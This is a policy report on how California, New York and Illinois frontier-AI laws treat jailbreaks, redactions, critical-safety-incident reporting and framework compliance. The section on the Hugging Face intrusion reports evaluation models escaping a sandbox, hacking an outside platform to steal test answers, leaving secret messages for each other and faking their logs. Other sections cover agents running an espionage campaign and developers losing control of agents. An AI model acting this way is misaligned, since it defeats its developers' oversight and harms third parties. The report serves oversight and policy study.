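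Two figures from 2026 show how similar percentages can mean different things. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the export controls, it added a classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique that had led to the controls "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That one known technique therefore succeeds less than 1% of the time, but an attacker might repeat it or try another. In Gray Swan's chat test of Fable 5.1, the attacker obtained useful information on 2 of 200 queries, which is also 1%. This is the share of queries on which the attacker eventually succeeded, so it already includes any repeated attempts, and putting it into the formula would count them twice.

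Gray Swan's attacker got no useful information on the 100 harmful queries, which is good evidence that its success rate was low, but the true rate could still have been a few percent. If the attacker could succeed on 3% of all such queries, a random sample of 100 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time.

A useful report would say how many attempts were made per query, how skilled the attackers were, how much time they had, which version they attacked, and whether the filters and account monitoring were on. These details wouldn't help anyone carry out a jailbreak. DIGIT could consider requiring them in New York.

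### What redaction can hide

METR's October 2026 review is a rare chance to compare a company's public account with what outsiders concluded from the internal one. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the internal version of the August report. Their review covered misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions, rather than misuse, so it provides no evidence about how well Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks.

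Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful member of the public could therefore have overestimated the monitoring and could not have discovered the mistake from the public version.

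Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since describing what monitoring misses could help someone avoid it. Similarly, publishing a jailbreak lets other people use it. But a company can usually keep the method secret and still report how long a jailbreak took to find, how widely it worked and whether engineers have fixed it. The UK institute published such figures for GPT-5.5.

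Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Even so, the public learned of the reviewers' doubts only because Anthropic allowed them to publish.

METR had clearer terms for its November review of another part of the same report, on the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning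 threshold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar assurance that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

SB 53 does not require an outsider to give that assurance about a transparency report, and the developer describes and justifies its own redactions. Northgate could truthfully write that it removed test details to protect public safety, whether those details showed that its safeguards held for a week or failed in ten minutes.

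## Deciding whether a jailbreak must be reported to the state

People keep attacking a model's safeguards after release, and some succeed. The developer must report a successful jailbreak to the state only if it amounts to a "critical safety incident". Most jailbreaks do not, because the definition depends on injuries, very large damage or deception by the model. An attacker can defeat a safeguard completely without causing any of these.

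### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define the term identically. The statutory text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lists four kinds of event. The labels in the first column do not appear in the statute.

| Clause | What must have happened | Harm required |
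|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Somebody accessed, altered or copied out a frontier model's weights without permission | A death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk became real | Apparently more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | A frontier model got out of control | A death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it must not have arisen in a test designed to elicit it |

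A single injury, such as a broken wrist, would satisfy the injury requirement for stolen weights or loss of control. The clause on catastrophic harm is less clear about how much harm it requires, because it refers only to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If an attack that could have killed thousands injured 30 people, the state could argue that the risk had materialised. The developer would answer that a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm above a set threshold, and that the attack did not pass it. Arnold and Llerena interpret the clause as the developer would, and they are probably right.

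Late amendments limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to the California State Assembly's September 2025 bill analysis.

Even officials have described the definition loosely. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, mentions death, bodily injury and billion-dollar damage but omits deception. In the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, discusses loss of control as if it had to threaten 50 people or a billion dollars, although one injury is enough under the statute's loss-of-control clause.

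### A procedure for jailbreaks

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can work through these questions in order:

1. Is the model a frontier model? If not, the developer has no duty to report, although California and Illinois encourage it to.
2. Did the model deceive its developer in the way the deception clause describes? If so, the developer must report.
3. Has the incident killed or injured anyone, or damaged property? If not, the developer has no duty to report.
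4. Did the harm pass the catastrophic threshold, through conduct on the statutory list? If so, the developer must report.
5. Did unauthorised access to the weights, or a loss of control, kill or injure anyone? If so, the developer must report. Otherwise it has no duty.

The deception clause applies only when the model deceives the developer. Many jailbreaks involve a lie, but when a user lies about who she is to get a forbidden answer, she is deceiving the model, and her lie does not trigger the clause.

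A jailbreak could still lead to that kind of deception. If a user told a jailbroken agent to hide its work from the company's monitoring, and it did, the state could point out that the clause does not require the model to act on its own initiative. The developer would reply that the user did the deceiving and the model was only a tool. The state would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be hard if the agent had hidden something minor.

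Loss of control is harder to interpret because none of the laws defines it. A jailbreak probably doesn't qualify, although a regulator could argue that a developer has lost control of its model once a stranger can make it give forbidden help. California's legislative findings distinguish "malicious uses" from "malfunctions", and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Loss of control fits better with malfunctions, while a jailbreak is a malicious use. The New York and Illinois acts lack this passage, so courts there would depend more on the ordinary meaning of the phrase. They would probably reach the same result, since a jailbroken model is usually under the control of the person who jailbroke it.

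### Five cases

The table applies the procedure to five cases, assuming in each that the model is a frontier model and that the law is in force.

| Case | Must the developer report it? | What decides the case | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger publishes a universal jailbreak, and no harm follows | No | There is no harm, and the model did not deceive its developer | Slight |
| A user obtains expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and police stop him in time | No | Under the catastrophic-harm clause, the risk has to become real | Slight |
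| The same user releases the weapon and kills 60 people | Yes | The catastrophic-harm clause applies | Some, if similar information was public elsewhere |
| Spies direct Claude in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, as happened in 2025 | No | The known harm is far below the threshold, and people directed the attacks | Some, over how much direction people gave |
| A jailbreak leads to one injury | Probably not | The loss-of-control clause would have to cover jailbreaks | Considerable, if an agent acted alone |

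The definition has little to do with the condition of the safeguards. The published jailbreak might work on every forbidden question about weapons, and thousands of people might copy it before the developer could respond, but the developer would still have no duty to tell the state. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that when someone gets around a layer of the company's safeguards, as happened in June, "we fix it and we publish it". These laws would not have required Anthropic to report such a discovery unless it had led to harm.

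The foiled weapons plot shows a gap in the emergency rule. A developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority after learning that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously hurt someone. The rule therefore applies only once a critical safety incident exists, and three of the four categories of incident require that someone has already been harmed. If Northgate discovered that a user had obtained the weapons help and planned to use it the next day, the rule would not clearly require it to call the police.

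The state could argue that this makes little sense in a safety law. But the 24-hour rule still has a purpose on the narrow reading, because it covers an attack that has already hurt people and could hurt more, and a deceptive model that has not hurt anyone yet. Northgate would presumably call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

When the attack kills 60 people, Northgate must report it if its model's expert-level help materially contributed. It might argue that the model gave only information available elsewhere in much the same form. If the attacker used a false name, Northgate might not learn that its model had helped him until investigators searched his computer.

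Guru told the hearing that her team investigated the espionage campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included government agencies, and the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work, using ordinary, publicly available tools. Anthropic shut the operation down, notified the victims, worked with the authorities and published an account of it.

SB 53 was not yet in force, and it probably would not have required a report even if it had been. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that humans gave Claude direction and oversight, although it executed most of the operation on its own. The state could argue that people who leave 80% to 90% of the work to a machine are not meaningfully supervising it. It would then have to show more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Secrets can be intangible property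 and may be very valuable, but a spy who copies a file leaves the owner's copy in place, so it is not obvious that the owner has lost any property.

Whether a single injury must be reported depends on what the jailbroken model did. If a user followed its instructions and poisoned a neighbour, the user was in control throughout, and the developer probably has no duty to report. If the user directed a jailbroken agent at a hospital's computers and left, and a patient was hurt when equipment failed, the state has a stronger argument for requiring a report, because nobody was controlling the agent when it caused the injury. The developer could respond that the agent was still doing what the user had asked. A cautious company would report this case anyway, since filing a short report is easier than a dispute over whether it should have filed one.

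### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first public test of the reporting rules came in July 2026 and did not involve a jailbreak. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

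Around 9 July, the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and they broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Assembly's background paper. It detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. According to Covino and colleagues, OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

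OpenAI had switched off the filters itself, and no outside user had tricked the models into helping. The intrusion is therefore evidence about how OpenAI contained its models during tests, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the company's public safeguards resist jailbreaks. It is relevant to reporting because it shows how officials apply the definition of a critical safety incident when a serious event injures nobody.

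Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the hack.

Arnold and Llerena had already analyzed the definition in July and reached a less certain conclusion. They ruled out every clause except the one on deception, because there were no known deaths or injuries and financial damage was limited. They divided the deception clause into three elements.

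| Element of the deception clause | Arnold and Llerena's reading in July | Effect of later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring | Possible, because they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. It was not public whether they had tried to hide this. | Makes it more likely |
| The behaviour arose outside a test designed to elicit it | Arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task, with no plan for an attack on a real company | Little |
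| The behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk | The hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and far from the mass harm in the statute | Little |

In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published a report that found the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Falsifying logs is a much clearer example of deceiving a developer's monitoring than merely using a forbidden method to get an answer.

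KQED read the second element differently, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. A test of hacking skill would not fall under the exclusion just because the models cheated during it.

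The remaining element is increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities could make future catastrophes more likely, so ability alone cannot satisfy this element. The state could reasonably point out that the clause does not require harm, and that these models had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. The statute lists both as conduct that can lead to a catastrophe. The case for a mandatory report was therefore stronger by September than when Snow testified, although a court could still decide that the incident was too far from a billion-dollar disaster.

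After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Guru said that the models had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside evaluator had left the internet connection open, although the instructions stated there was none, and some of the real organisations had names similar to the fictional targets. On that account, the models seem to have attacked the wrong targets without deceiving Anthropic, so the deception clause would not apply. One case also involved a model below the frontier threshold, so SB 53 would not have covered it even if the model had been deceptive.

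### Deadlines and contents

New York's codified law (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act set shorter reporting deadlines than California does.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
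| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Cal OES | DIGIT | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| First annual report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The event that starts the reporting period may matter as much as the number of days allowed. Suppose police tell Northgate on Monday that a man who killed 60 people had probably used its model, and Northgate confirms this two weeks later. In New York, the company might have to report by Thursday if the police had given it enough evidence. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed the facts, and had 15 days from then to report.

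If the Hugging Face intrusion had qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 18 July, California's reporting deadline would have been 2 August. OpenAI announced the intrusion publicly 12 days before that, so the state would not necessarily have learned of it any sooner through a mandatory report. A reporting requirement could have entitled the state to a written account, but that account could have been very short.

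A California report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. For the mass-casualty case, Northgate could write that a user had obtained help with a chemical weapon and used the weapon to kill 60 people. It would not have to explain which safeguard had failed, whether other users had exploited the same weakness, or whether it had fixed the problem. The law allows the company to amend the report when it learns more but does not require it to.

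Arnold and Llerena list questions they would have wanted answered about the July intrusion, including how OpenAI detected it, how long detection took, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. Even the outside investigation left some of these unanswered. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been. A state agency with a right to demand documents would not have had to accept those terms.

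### Confidential reports and public channels

The public will not normally see incident reports, because all three states exempt them from their public records laws. In California, Cal OES or the attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety. DIGIT may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion.

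There is good reason to keep a report secret while the jailbreak still works, because the details could help other people use it. That reason weakens once the developer has fixed the problem, but the exemption has no end date. The public will instead get annual reports that combine and anonymise the information. Since only a few companies are likely to file reports, an agency may have to leave out most details to avoid identifying them. If no company has reported an incident, the first California report will contain very little.

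Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to an online portal where both developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially. On 10 November 2026, New York opened a portal for developers to register, and the public will be able to report incidents once the law is in effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

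These channels could help when a victim notices an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. But each state has to review reports from developers and can choose whether to review those from the public. The states also ask the person reporting to explain why the event is a critical safety incident. Hugging Face could have described the break-in on 16 July, but it could hardly have shown that a frontier model had deceived its developer without knowing who the developer was. A researcher who found a universal jailbreak could also use the portal, but the state would not have to review a finding that had caused no harm.

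### Whether to require reports of near misses

New York's original act defined reportable incidents more broadly. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, developers would have had 72 hours to report events that provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak that produced expert-level weapons help might well have met that test even if no one was injured. The amended act replaced this definition with California's.

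Arnold and Llerena want lawmakers to lower the reporting threshold further. They argue that the government would learn little from a report of a disaster that it would not already know, and that it needs information before people are hurt. They think developers should report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or that expose failures of safety and security. They would make stolen weights and loss of control reportable even if no one is injured. They also want agencies to have investigative powers and the authority to adjust the rules as they learn which events matter.

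Covino and colleagues similarly recommend standard rules for reporting incidents that occur inside companies, covering what a report must contain, who receives it and when. They also suggest that Congress ask each developer how many times in the past year its models acted outside their authorised limits, and how many of those events it disclosed to anyone.

On 18 November, Newsom's administration recommended expanding incident reporting, citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

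Cal OES had defended the narrow definition two months earlier, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That argument is reasonable, and it is even stronger for jailbreaks. Suppose 50 million people use Northgate's chatbot each week, and one in 100,000 of them gets some forbidden help. If Northgate had to report every case, it would send the state 500 reports a week, most of them about harmless or trivial answers, and officials could easily miss a serious one.

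Over-reporting would also occupy engineers with paperwork while they were trying to fix a weakness, and it would leave the agency holding a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into its files. A company might also look less hard for weaknesses if it had to report each one it found. To address this last problem, Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reporting by doing less testing. They would also allow periodic, anonymised reports for less urgent events, and a brief initial notice when a full report would distract from the response.

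These objections are much weaker against a duty limited to serious safeguard failures. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in about 30 systems over two years. One report for each system would have meant about 15 a year, few enough for an agency to read. But if every model has a universal jailbreak, an official learns very little from a report that one exists. A useful report would include how much effort the jailbreak took, whether anyone outside the tests had used it, how much dangerous help it produced, and how long the developer took to fix it.

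A state could therefore treat tests and real misuse differently. Northgate might send a confidential quarterly summary of the universal jailbreaks its testers had found, and notify the state within 72 hours if a real user had obtained expert-level weapons help. It would have to call the police within 24 hours if that user seemed likely to act soon, even if no one had been hurt. This would cover the foiled chemical plot without sending the state hundreds of trivial reports. A company with poor monitoring would still report fewer cases of misuse than one that looked carefully, so officials could not treat a low number as proof of strong safeguards.

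California would need a new statute to make such a change, because Cal OES's only rulemaking power over incident reports is to choose federal rules that companies may follow instead. DIGIT has broader rulemaking power and could ask for regular summaries of safeguard failures, but a developer might object that lawmakers deliberately removed the wider definition of an incident from the act.

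## Checking whether a developer followed its framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its published framework but sets out no procedure for checking whether it has. An investigator has to establish which version of the framework applied, what the developer promised in it, and what evidence would show that it kept the promise. The investigator then has to obtain that evidence and interpret any unclear wording. Most of these steps proved difficult in the first public dispute under the law, which concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

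OpenAI released the model in early February 2026. It was the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which roughly means that it might automate serious attacks or the discovery of exploitable flaws. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not implemented safeguards the framework required at that level. OpenAI rejected the allegation and said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

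The disputed safeguards were meant to control a misaligned model rather than to prevent misuse, so the dispute provides little evidence about how well OpenAI's models resist jailbreaks. But an investigator would check a promise about jailbreaks in the same way.

### Finding the version that applied

A developer's compliance depends on the version of its framework in force when it acted. For OpenAI in February, that was version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, until May. In its reported reply to the Midas Project, OpenAI argued about what the Preparedness Framework meant, not about whether SB 53 made it binding.

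Checking whether OpenAI followed its framework has become harder now that it has two documents. In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories, including cyber offence and loss of control, and assigning it a risk tier in each. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not mention these tiers.

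OpenAI had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework instead. It replied that the newer document explained how the practices in the Preparedness Framework fit regulatory requirements. That answer would be more persuasive if the two documents covered the same risks, but the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

Anyone with a saved copy of a public framework can take this first step, unless the developer has redacted the relevant passage. Checking a redacted passage requires access to the full text. New York's original act would have given the state attorney general that access, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the final version, developers send their reports to DIGIT instead.

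### Isolating the promise

The commitment at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is one line in a table. OpenAI's requirements for models with High cybersecurity capability include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The commitment therefore covers OpenAI's own use of the model, although much of the public argument was about its release to customers.

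The neighbouring column of the table describes the risk that a model able to get past OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's ability to track other dangers, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing them.

OpenAI reads that phrase as a condition for requiring the safeguards. It wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The Midas Project goes by the column that states the requirement, which doesn't include that condition.

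The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, though a court might not adopt it. The disputed line begins with the word "Require", and OpenAI could easily have included the condition it reads into that line. OpenAI's reading is still possible. The requirements are in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and a safeguard against a specific risk may be unnecessary if the risk cannot arise. A separate table also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy.

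A numerical promise can raise the same kind of question. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the Midas Project, reports that xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but an investigator today would have to decide whether the promise covered coding models before using the score to judge whether xAI had kept it.

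### Deciding what evidence would settle it

On the Midas Project's reading, an investigator would need to show that OpenAI's staff used the model on a large scale without the required safeguards. OpenAI published much of this evidence itself. Its system card describes a monitoring system that covered all internal use of its Codex coding tool through the standard software. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check the model's actions before they took effect. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

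That is close to an admission, if the framework did require the safeguards. The remaining gap is that "large-scale" has no figure attached. OpenAI has said its Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment, but an investigator would want to know how many people used the model and for what.

OpenAI's interpretation requires evidence of whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company wrote that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks completed by typing commands into a computer. It concluded from the proxies and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

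Mowshowitz goes further in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, arguing that if OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, it should have treated the model as having it. OpenAI reasoned this way about cybersecurity, applying the High label without definitive evidence because it could not rule out High capability. The framework doesn't clearly require the same caution about long-range autonomy, which it lists as a subject for further research. Still, OpenAI would have trouble explaining why uncertainty called for more protection in one case and less in the other.

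Public documents can settle only some questions about whether a developer followed its framework. OpenAI's system cards are good evidence that it did not publish risk tiers with its new models, but the company might still have assigned them internally. If it promised only to assign tiers, an investigator would need its internal records to check whether it did. Even if those records exist, OpenAI might have broken its separate duty to summarise its risk assessments when it released each model.

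Sometimes outsiders can't tell which model a company tested. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the update ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, so the Midas Project suspected that users had already been talking to that model. The Midas Project could have checked this quickly in Google's records, but it had no right to see them.

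### Who can obtain the evidence

| Who | What they can obtain | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Documents, by subpoena; disclosures from employees | Sue for a civil penalty |
| Cal OES | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Pass on incident reports and publish annual summaries |
| DIGIT, from 2027 | Registrations, incident reports and quarterly risk assessments | Write rules; penalise some disclosure and assessment violations |
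| New York attorney general, from 2027 | Tips through a whistleblower portal; evidence from the office's own investigations | Sue large developers |
| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | Evidence for a yearly audit | Report on compliance |
| Other outside evaluators | Whatever the developer lets them see | Publish, if their agreement with the developer allows it |

In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The law does not let the attorney general routinely inspect a developer's test results, so the office has to open an investigation and demand them.

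A company can slow this checking down. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If these allegations are accurate, even an attorney general with subpoenas and a widely reported attack to investigate could not quickly get a full list of incidents.

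Cal OES receives useful documents but has little power to follow up on them. If a Northgate risk summary omitted a jailbreak test, the office could ask about it, but SB 53 does not let the office penalize the company for declining to answer. The office would have to refer the matter to the attorney general.

New York has given its regulator more powers and resources. DIGIT's parent department can write rules and has broad enforcement authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must register through DIGIT's online portal by 1 January 2027 and pay assessments that fund the state's oversight. Registration will give officials a list of companies to check, but it won't show whether those companies kept their promises.

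DIGIT could use its rules to make checks easier, for example by requiring developers to record how they met each commitment in their frameworks. A rule requiring an outside audit would be riskier, since lawmakers deleted that requirement from the act.

The office is also very new. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman was previously head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT will also write annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act.

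On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement team called the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office, and develop policy proposals. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office, to lead it and was still hiring staff.

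*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports with other states. This would be most useful to states with weaker powers. For example, if DIGIT required detailed test records, California officials could learn what to ask for in a subpoena.

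### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees know things that public documents leave out, such as which tests the company skipped and what managers thought of the results. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

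The whistleblower protections in the California Legislature's text cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A member of Northgate's jailbreak testing team would probably qualify. A contractor would not, and an engineer from another team who noticed that a filter was switched off might not.

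The criticism is fair, but the gap is smaller than it appears for breaches of a framework. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, so the engineer could rely on the general law if she told the attorney general that Northgate had skipped a promised test.

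She would be in a weaker position if she thought Northgate's safeguards were dangerously poor but the company had broken no promise. With no violation to report, she would need SB 53's separate protection for warnings about catastrophic danger, which applies only to covered employees. Such concerns are likely to be common under a law that lets companies set their own level of safety.

New York dropped the section on employees from its act, although its general labour law still protects workers who report suspected violations. In September 2026, the attorney general's office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. A tip could prompt an investigation even if the employee had no documents to attach.

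### Outside evaluators and the Illinois audits

California and New York give outside evaluators no right to enter a company or see its records. OpenAI voluntarily gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. Both produced useful findings about what the model could do or how its safeguards performed. But they published work on the model, not on whether OpenAI had followed its framework. To determine that, they would have needed to see how the company used the model internally and how its managers reached their decision.

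Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits starting in 2028. The law doesn't set a required level of jailbreak resistance, so for misuse safeguards the auditor mainly judges whether the developer has substantially complied with its own promises.

If such an audit had covered GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor could have looked for facts that outsiders lacked, such as how many employees used the model and why the Safety Advisory Group thought it lacked long-range autonomy. The auditor would still have needed to choose between two readings of the table. The word "substantially" could allow an auditor to excuse a company that adopted a debatable reading in good faith. A yearly audit could also come many months after the release, too late to prevent any harm from the missing safeguards.

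Gallagher doubts that audits will achieve much when the company writes the rules. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because she believes Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. This is a critic's view of Anthropic's motives, but her point about audits is sound, because a clean report on a weak framework could make a company look safer than it is.

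### Who decides what the words mean

When a company and its critics disagree about a framework, only a court can make a binding decision, and in California only if the attorney general sues. As Gallagher points out, no independent body resolves such disputes before a company releases a model. OpenAI in effect decided its own dispute by explaining what it had meant in the system card for the model whose release depended on that interpretation.

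Nathan Calvin of Encode rejected that explanation. He argued that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz also thought the wording was clear. But he added that SB 53 was punishing OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it, which would give developers more reason to write vague commitments.

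A court could decide either way. In contract disputes, judges often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, and OpenAI wrote its framework. If a company could cure a breach by announcing what it had meant, its commitments would hardly constrain it. But a framework is not a contract, and judges are reluctant to penalize a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. OpenAI also published its interpretation on the day of the release, which is evidence that it wasn't trying to hide anything.

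The fairest test is probably what an informed reader would have understood before the dispute began. Under that test, OpenAI's explanation would carry little weight because it came too late, and the case would depend on the table itself. The company could have avoided the problem by clarifying the framework first, as the Midas Project said it should have.

No court has considered the question. In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The office could be investigating in secret, or it might have looked at the table and decided that the case was too uncertain.

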